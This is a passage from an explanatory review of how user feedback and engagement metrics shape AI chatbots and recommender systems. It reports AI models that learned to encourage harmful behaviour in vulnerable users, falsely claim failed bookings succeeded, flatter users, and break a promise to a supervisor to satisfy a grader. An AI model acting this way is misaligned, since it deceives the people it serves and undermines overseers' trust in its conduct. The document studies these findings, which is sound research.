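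OpenAI then changed how it reviews releases. It committed to blocking a release over behavior problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

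### Simulated users who reward manipulation

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced much worse behavior in simulation, as reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, then ran new conversations with the updated version. They wrote prompts for four kinds of use in which they expected problems, with a total of about 128,000 opening situations.

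In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft and gave good ratings when the chatbot supported it. The model learned to encourage these users and even advise them on how to go ahead. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question revealed, however extreme.

In the booking setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or act as though it had not yet tried to book. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the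 model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

At first, harmful replies could win approval from every simulated user. That is implausible for therapy, where many people value a hard truth, so the team split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while advising everyone else properly.

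Such a small group is enough because the model can use the conversation to distinguish gameable users from the rest. Harmful replies that only the 2% receive don't lower the ratings from the other 98%, so the reward doesn't discourage those replies. The result held even when the profiles did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round, did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

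Filtering failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it talked people out of their trips instead, which the judge was less able to recognize.

Standard tests missed most of this. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behavior, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was fixed. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable as a sign of harm. When a model was allowed to reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful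 advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a model that exploits a small group of users, if those users reward harmful replies and the model can recognize them. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how many real people behave this way. The researchers judged an experiment with real users too costly and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

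### Later experiments on approval

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses several of these settings and adds non-gameable users to two that lacked them. Its reward is predicted user satisfaction, which a model can also raise harmlessly by improving its tone or personalizing its replies. Safety training again changed how much harmful behavior emerged, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the setting's design. This fits the mixed results of 2024 and makes it hard to recommend any one remedy in general.

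Approval from an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten cases. Disinformation rose by 188.6% in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other's. Real people also compared product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. In the automated check, that model's rate of misrepresentation had risen slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

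The clearest test with live users produced a milder problem. Han and colleagues rewarded Meta AI for predicted heart reactions and compared three versions in production, each on at least a million prompts. Users gave more hearts as the reward's weight increased. The version that gave the reward the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people tend to leave hearts when saying goodbye.

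### Learning to follow the grader

A model could also learn to work out who is judging and give that judge the preferred answer, which is a more general behavior than flattery. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested for this. They define reward-seeking as behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or an automated test.

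Ordinary observation can't detect reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers some feature f, such as a particular style of code, while the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy's work had the feature:

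$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

G is the grader's supposed preference and D is the developer's. A gap of zero means that the two beliefs make no difference, and a large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's supposed preference. The comparison needs two copies because articles about a style of code could make any model use that style more, regardless of who is said to prefer it.

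The team applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

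The measure also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original.

None of these graders was a user clicking thumbs-up, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may reason about graders on programming tasks but use simpler rules about what satisfies people in ordinary chat. But the experiments make it plausible that training can teach a model to satisfy its grader regardless of what its developers intend. When the reward comes from users, the grader is also the person the model should serve, so the conflict is between what that person rates highly and what is good for them.

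### How people rated conversations that could harm them

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. A version of Claude classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read them. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

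Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Claude seldom introduced the false beliefs. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In some cases this continued until Claude was "confirming" an elaborate story of surveillance and persecution.

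To find out whether people like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average when people had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. The low-rated conversations often contained regret, for instance from people who had sent a message that Claude wrote and then felt that it wasn't them.

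The pattern suggests that people give an AI lower ratings for harm they notice and may reward harm they don't notice. But this is a correlation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, people who leave ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

A bias in users' raw clicks also may not reach the trained model. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not make such replies much more or less common, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected it.

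### When users can catch a bad answer

Jackson and colleagues claim that real users expose a cheating model. This is reasonable for Cursor's coding agent, because feedback on most tasks arrives within an hour and programmers can try an edit before deciding whether to keep it. Cursor expects longer tasks to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

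People can misjudge even code if they evaluate it too quickly. Williams and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues that human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and programming questions. So a quick thumbs-up for code that looks right is weaker evidence that the code works than an edit that programmers keep.

Users often rate advice before they can know whether it was good. Liang and colleagues measured the consequences in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants shopped for a product that met a certain requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about its features only from a chatbot. They rated the chatbot as soon as they had decided whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product, which counted as regret. Half the participants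 used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Model trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
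| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have found the two models about equal, with the worse one slightly ahead. With the first model, people's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done. The experiment shows that real people failed to notice bad advice until they saw the outcome. It doesn't show what a model would have learned from real shoppers' ratings, because language models supplied the ratings used in training.

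Some people recognize sycophancy without waiting to see how things turn out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed it and stopped using the chatbot for anything but practical tasks. That protects them but probably does little for the training data, since they no longer have the personal conversations in which they could criticize the flattery. The remaining ratings come from people who mind flattery less or haven't noticed it.

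The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* credits direct user signals with protecting against reward hacking, but the same problem limits that protection. Those signals still contain people's mistakes, which a system can learn to exploit. This is also true of thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI notes that they usually mean something went wrong, but in the simulated booking conversations the tool had failed, and the bad rating penalized the chatbot for admitting it.

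OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction implies asking users for ratings later. This should work for televisions and flights, because buyers and travelers eventually find out whether they were misled. It would help less with false beliefs. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and some had already ended relationships or lost money. Later ratings could also reward a system for influencing people over a longer period. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve, although their own attempts to train on conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to show this.

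## How product metrics and release tests steer designers

User reactions can change an AI system even when no model trains on them, because product teams use them to decide what to release. A team chooses a metric, tests changes on some of its users, and keeps those that raise the metric. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of process "human-driven RL". In reinforcement learning terms, a release is the action, the change in the metric is the reward, and the team's rule for choosing releases is the policy. The company can learn by trial and error what raises the metric even if its software only predicts clicks.

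A simple model shows how much depends on the metric. Suppose each proposed change has an effect m on the metric and an effect v on what users would value on reflection. Both effects follow a bell curve around zero, and their correlation is ρ. If the team releases exactly those changes that raise the metric, the share that also benefits users is

$$P(v>0\mid m>0)=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

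With a correlation of 0.3, about 60% of the releases help users and 40% harm them, and a correlation of −0.3 reverses those figures. The metric goes up with every release in both cases, so the team can't tell from its test results which case it is in.

The correlation can also fall over time. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of social media feeds that relied heavily on predicted clicks. Publishers then learned to write clickbait, which made clicks a worse sign of valuable content. People who decide how to use a model's predictions can notice and correct such problems, which is an advantage over a fully automatic system. But they are less likely to do so once they care about the metric itself.

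### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) explains how people come to care about a metric in this way. Someone starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device offers a simplified version, usually a number, which comes to dominate the person's decisions. Nguyen, a philosopher, describes a couple on a long-planned European vacation who refused to go to the opera with their friend because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits.

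Value capture begins when a person who uses a number as a guide stops asking whether it serves what they care about. A walker who aims for a daily step count, asks after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drops the target if they don't has not been captured. Often people who have been captured still describe their values as before, but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. Nguyen calls this "application capture". For example, an academic may sincerely say that they care about truth and still measure each article by its citations.

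Groups can be captured too, although this is hard to tell from outside. When a national ranking of American law schools appeared, many administrators followed it because donations and applications depended on it, whatever they privately valued. Many applicants, however, came to care about the ranking for its own sake. Product teams could be in either position. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that YouTube's metrics influence both staff pay and software design, so an employee has reason to pursue them without believing in them. Outsiders can sometimes observe whether a company changes or drops a metric that conflicts with its original purpose.

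Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, and many people accept it willingly because it motivates them. But they stop adjusting their values to their own lives. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder rock faces, as the sport's difficulty scale encourages, and happy after switching to elegant climbs. An institution's metric is harder to adjust to one person's life because it has to be easy to count and the same for everyone. This is especially true of a formula that ranks posts for billions of people.

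### YouTube: from views to watch time to satisfaction

Until March 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to increase views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It then switched to watch time. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) presented this as a way to favor videos that people watch over those they click through. Views fell by almost 20% in a day. In Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*, Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, recalls that the drop was scary because the whole company had been working to increase views.

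This was a controlled use of a proxy, in Nguyen's sense, since YouTube gave up a fifth of its views, then its main metric, when it judged that they no longer measured the right thing. The new metric, watch time, also suited the business. In August 2012, YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and added that more watching means more revenue for its partners. It later set and reached a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. According to Bergen and Shaw, some employees and outside critics objected that pursuing watch time favored videos that were outrageous or offensive.

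Next, in 2016, YouTube gave more weight to satisfaction, which it estimates from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. According to YouTube's own history of its recommendations, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime". A half-hour video rated three stars therefore adds nothing, while a five-minute video rated five stars adds five minutes. Few people answer the surveys, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* puts the number of surveys at millions a month.

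By 2019 YouTube had also introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time", but had not decided how to calculate it. Viewers' opinions were an uncertain measure of quality. Bergen and Shaw cite a channel, accused by critics of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had over 30 times more likes than dislikes because its viewers already agreed with it. Viewers can also organize to give a video bad ratings, as they did with YouTube's own year-in-review video in 2018.

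YouTube now overrides its viewers' preferences on some subjects. In its history, the company writes that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still doesn't want to recommend such a video. Human evaluators rate these "borderline" videos, and a model applies their judgments to the rest of the site. After YouTube began to demote the videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them from recommendations, excluding channels they subscribed to, fell by 70%. The drop came from applying the company's idea of quality rather than from better measurement of what viewers want.

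### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. He gave well-being as the reason. Research suggested that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than contact with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another reason in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

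Facebook had just over a month to turn "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a formula. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how it set the weights. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how much more their authors would then post. So the weights partly reflected what people valued and partly what kept them contributing. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

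| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could qualify as significant by having at least five different words or word pieces. Because the formula didn't account for whether an exchange was friendly, a short insult from a stranger could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like earned at most one point before any adjustment for closeness.

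*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

By the company's own measures, MSI worked for a while, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of daily Facebook users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, while Metz cites an internal note that credits MSI with increasing time in the News Feed. But many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had become worse, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

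#### What political parties chose to post

Political parties also responded to the formula. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers described complaints from parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties' response is exogenous feedback, since Facebook's formula did not account for what they would write in the future.

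The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and outside data only partly support it. Stars and Stripes (2021) carried an analysis of the main Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics firm. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Much of the fighting took place on unofficial pages, which the analysis didn't cover. The evidence that Facebook rewarded attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it changed what parties posted.

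#### Corrections, and a limit on them

In spring 2020, Facebook revised the formula for posts about politics and health. It gave less weight to predicted reshares and comments further down the sharing chain, after tests showed that this limited false content. Later that year, it cut the "angry" reaction to zero points. The options were zero and 0.5, and staff asked the communications team which would be easier to defend in public.

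Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change in reshares to all posts. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing it, "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced this metric to promote well-being, but it had become a condition for other changes meant to protect users. An internal Facebook test plan lists MSI and the number of sessions among its "core growth metrics".

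This looks like application capture, where the company still talks about meaningful contact but bases its decisions on the metric. A simpler explanation is that Facebook wanted engagement from the start and MSI measured what its leaders cared about. The documents show both motives, so they don't establish which explanation is right, but the result for users was much the same either way.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

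Chatbot users can influence a design more directly, by protesting. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o's April update for sycophancy, but some users had built their work around the model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Chief executive Sam Altman soon promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI restored it within a week. The company also made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

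GPT-4o's manner strongly attracted some people, their attachment led them to protest, and the protest affected the tone of its successor, GPT-5. The protesters were not typical users, because people who had found GPT-4o's flattery unpleasant or had stopped using it had little reason to ask for its return. The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of attachment, because users had to pay for access and select the model themselves. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

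The protests are good evidence that GPT-4o's sudden withdrawal hurt people, but weak evidence that the model had been good for them, since people can miss an unhealthy relationship as much as a healthy one. A developer can respond to the loss by giving users notice and time to adjust, without giving the next model the same personality. Changing GPT-5's tone went further because it also affected people who had never become attached to GPT-4o.

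### Ranking by what people say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Clicks and watch time are evidence of revealed preferences, while surveys collect stated ones. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that critics of engagement metrics still have to say what should replace them, because most AI systems need some metric to optimize.

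Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference in a 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking, published in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about tweets from their own ranked feed and about tweets they would have seen in a newest-first feed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Reordering the tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have made the feed more of an echo chamber. Nobody used the reordered feed, so the audit couldn't measure whether people would have kept coming back to it.

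The best evidence on retention comes from the companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collected public evidence for about 20 propositions from a workshop with people from eight platforms. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley and Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, who both co-wrote the review. They accept that ranking by engagement improves long-term retention, but say that low-quality posts often get high engagement and that giving more weight to quality improves retention further.

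Their main example is a 2019 Facebook experiment that removed quality signals, such as predictions of clickbait, from some people's feeds. Those people eventually used Facebook less. According to Iyer, the signals hurt the company's metrics in the short term and took two years to show a benefit. A team that judges each release by a week-long A/B test would have rejected them.

YouTube found a benefit much sooner. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. The gain is small, but it means that optimizing for watch time had been a poor way to increase it. Chang and colleagues reported in 2026 that YouTube's newer method, which infers enjoyment from several signals at once, also did well in its A/B test. Companies chose to publish these results, and failed attempts to improve quality are probably less likely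 to become public.

Replacing engagement metrics can also harm other people. In 2021, after user surveys, Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts, as part of a broader effort to show less politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied over five million posts from 40 news organizations and found that news became less visible. By September 2025, Meta had announced in *Our approach to political content* that it would treat political posts more like other posts again. Users may have wanted less anger but not less news, and a general reduction in political content can't distinguish between the two.

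A more direct test is to change people's feeds based on their feedback. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which university researchers and Meta employees adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds this way over several months. This can show how people respond to a feed that follows their stated wishes, although volunteers may care more about their feeds than most users do.

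### The case for behavioral metrics, and a reply

Companies have good reasons to rely on behavioral data. It costs almost nothing to collect, covers everyone who uses the product, and is always up to date. Surveys reach fewer people, and some kinds of people answer more often than others. *Beyond Engagement*, the report of a 2020 workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, adds that frequent surveys make people less willing to answer the next one. Settings that let users adjust their own feeds don't solve the problem, since only 1–2% of users touch them. It is also easier to claim in a survey to want serious news than to fake months of reading it. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, relies on engagement for its recommendations, so advertising can't be the only reason organizations use it.

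Stray makes a related argument that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is plausible for many products, but people also return to things they wish they used less.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan develop this objection in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side that want different things. A simplified version shows the consequence. Suppose that after each video the impulse to continue wins with probability p, and otherwise the person stops. The expected number of further videos is then

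$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.5 the person watches one more video on average, and at p = 0.9 they watch nine more, so watch time rises steeply even if no video has become more worthwhile. Goodrow gives an everyday example from YouTube's history, in which people stay up late watching random videos instead of using the site to learn a language. In the model, engagement can also eventually reduce use, because the reflective side may decide to avoid the product altogether. That would fit the Facebook experiment, although people could also have left because their feeds were worse.

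The objection to treating watch time as a direct measure of value is strong. But survey answers may not always be closer to what people want, since people may describe who they would like to be, or rate a false video highly because they believe it. The two kinds of evidence are most useful where they disagree. A video that people finish but rate badly may be exploiting an impulse, and one they praise but never open may appeal only to their self-image.

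Some feedback takes little effort to give and still expresses a judgment. Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post that removes it from the feed. People use it much more than other controls, and Stray says it is a good predictor of how they would answer a survey question about the post. Partnership on AI proposes paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly, perhaps once a day. This would reduce missing answers and show how the same people's opinions change as the algorithm adjusts to them. An ordinary survey can't show that, and its answers come from people whose tastes the product may already have changed.

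## How deployed systems change the people they learn from

Developers treat people's reactions to a system as evidence of what those people want. If the system changes what they want, that evidence changes too. Many experiments have shown that AI can change people, but most measured what people wrote, believed or intended to do, and few came close to measuring what people value.

The difference matters because a changed belief and a changed value can lead to the same behavior. Consider someone who has argued with a friend. In a simple model, they apologize if

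$$p\,b>c$$

where p is how likely they think it is that they were in the wrong, b is how much they would then care about putting it right, and c is how unpleasant it is to apologize. With p = 0.6, b = 10 and c = 4, they apologize. If a chatbot convinces them that they were probably right, so that p falls to 0.3, they don't. If it leads them to care half as much about the friend, so that b falls to 5, they don't either. New evidence could correct the belief but would not restore the concern, and a record of what the person did looks the same in both cases.

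### What people write and say

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant's opinions influence its users. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested the next words whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media in one group and criticize it in the other. Participants who had an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone.

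Fast writers showed the largest effect, but people who spent four to six minutes on the task moved as well, which suggests that participants weren't just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The opinions people gave in the survey shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half as much as their posts, which shifted by about 0.5. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.)

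Few participants noticed the bias, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced. The posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence, which would be surprising if its arguments had gradually convinced people. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. The team deliberately used a strongly biased assistant, so the result shows what such a tool can do but is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

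A follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The study's topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These topics are weightier than the merits of social media, but opinions on them still mix beliefs with values. Someone may turn against the death penalty because they no longer think it deters murder, without any change in their values.

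AI may also affect how people talk. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of talks and podcasts, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became more common after its release. A change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in opinions, and even weaker evidence of a change in values.

### What people believe

Conversation with a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories explain their reasons to a chatbot, which then argued against those reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports that belief fell by 20% on average. Most people would call this an improvement, so influence by AI need not be harmful.

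Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human opponents in debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and gender, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This suggests that personal information makes AI more persuasive, but a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found little benefit from it. British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after discussing them with a model instructed to be persuasive. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you* that tailoring the arguments to the individual had only a small effect compared with changing the model's training or rhetorical strategy.

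Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a difference of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. These figures imply that a conversation of at most ten turns shifted people's views by about ten points in total.

In all three studies, researchers told the model what to argue, so the results show how much AI can change people's views when someone wants it to. Companies don't usually give their assistants such instructions, so we can't infer from these results how much ordinary use changes people's views as a side effect.

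### What feeds do to political attitudes

Social media feeds provide a better test of side effects, because their algorithms choose posts without instructions to promote a political view. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but showed no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A companion experiment reduced the posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

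*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched from newest-first to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

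That asymmetry explains much of the apparent conflict. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only tested removing the algorithm for people who had used it for years, and removing X's algorithm also had little effect. X's algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was removed. An experiment that removes an algorithm can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

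The platforms also differed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional media, which gave opinions a clear direction to move in, while a feed that strengthens each person's existing views might leave the average unchanged. The timing probably mattered too, since opinions may be hard to shift in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and critics of the Facebook study have pointed out that Meta made emergency changes to its normal algorithm during that period. The results do agree on some outcomes, as neither switch on X significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

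A change in policy priorities is closer to a change in values than a new opinion about a criminal investigation is, but it can still follow from a belief, such as that crime is rising. Both experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Everyone else kept posting for the audience they reached through the algorithm, as the European parties did when they adapted to Facebook's formula, so neither experiment measures what would happen if a platform changed its feed for everyone.

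### Learning a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people into a system trained on their answers, and from there to other people, which none of the experiments described so far did. In the study, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers then answered "sad" 65% of the time.

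The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose the faces give no clue, and 53% of past answers were "sad". Always answering "sad" matches 53% of those answers, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2%. Training the network to match past answers therefore pushes it toward always answering "sad". The network did this when the researchers trained it on random answers with this slight bias, but it did not exaggerate the bias when they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias.

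Next, 50 new people did the task. After some practice, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and saw the network's answer to each one after giving their own. They answered "sad" in an average of 56.3% of these trials, and the rate reached 61.4% by the end. They had learned the network's bias rather than copied its answers, since they judged each set of faces before seeing its answer.

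When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. Part of the difference came from their expectations, because people who thought the network was another participant still learned its bias, but less strongly. The same kind of learning can also help. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate.

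Another of the experiments used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

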